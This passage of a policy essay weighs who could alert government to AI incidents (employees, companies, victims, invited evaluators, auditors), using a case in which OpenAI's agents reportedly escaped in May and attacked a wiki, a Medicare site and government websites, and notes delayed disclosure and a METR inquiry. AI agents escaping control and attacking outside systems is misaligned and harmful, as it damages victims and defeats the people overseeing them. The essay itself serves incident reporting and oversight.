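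Insiders can also reveal that a company is withholding information about incidents. Koch, Turner and Scorah list later cases in which the public learned of attacks by OpenAI's agents, including attacks on a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. OpenAI kept at least one incident to itself for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman responded, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Any employee who knew could have told an official during those weeks.

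Outside evaluators bring expertise and can publish what they find, but the company decides what they see. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, starting on 29 July. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the first escapes in May and most of the damage to its own systems. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. METR took no payment and praised OpenAI's openness, but it acknowledged that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its judgement calls. Employees don't depend on such invitations, but they could lose their jobs.

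The table compares when each source could have told the government about the problem in this case.

| Source | Earliest realistic moment | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Around 26 May | Doesn't understand the danger, or is afraid to report it |
| Company with a duty to report near-misses | Soon after 27 June | Decides that the event doesn't count |
| Company under SB 53 | Possibly never | Most reporting duties begin only after serious harm |
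| Victim | By 16 July | Harm has already happened |
| Invited evaluator | After 29 July | Sees only what the company allows |

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones or review the companies' own investigations (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Logs would make employees' warnings much easier to check. An official with access to a company's log could look up the alert of 27 June and see what the company wrote about it at the time. A missing entry would also support the employee's story.

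The auditors promised in the White House accord of September 2026 could do some of this checking regularly, whereas METR came in only after a disaster. But President Trump called the accord only "morally binding". An auditor who follows a fixed plan may spend a week on a company's written procedures and never hear about the package server. Employees could tell the auditor where to look, but neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as introduced would protect them if they reported to a private firm.
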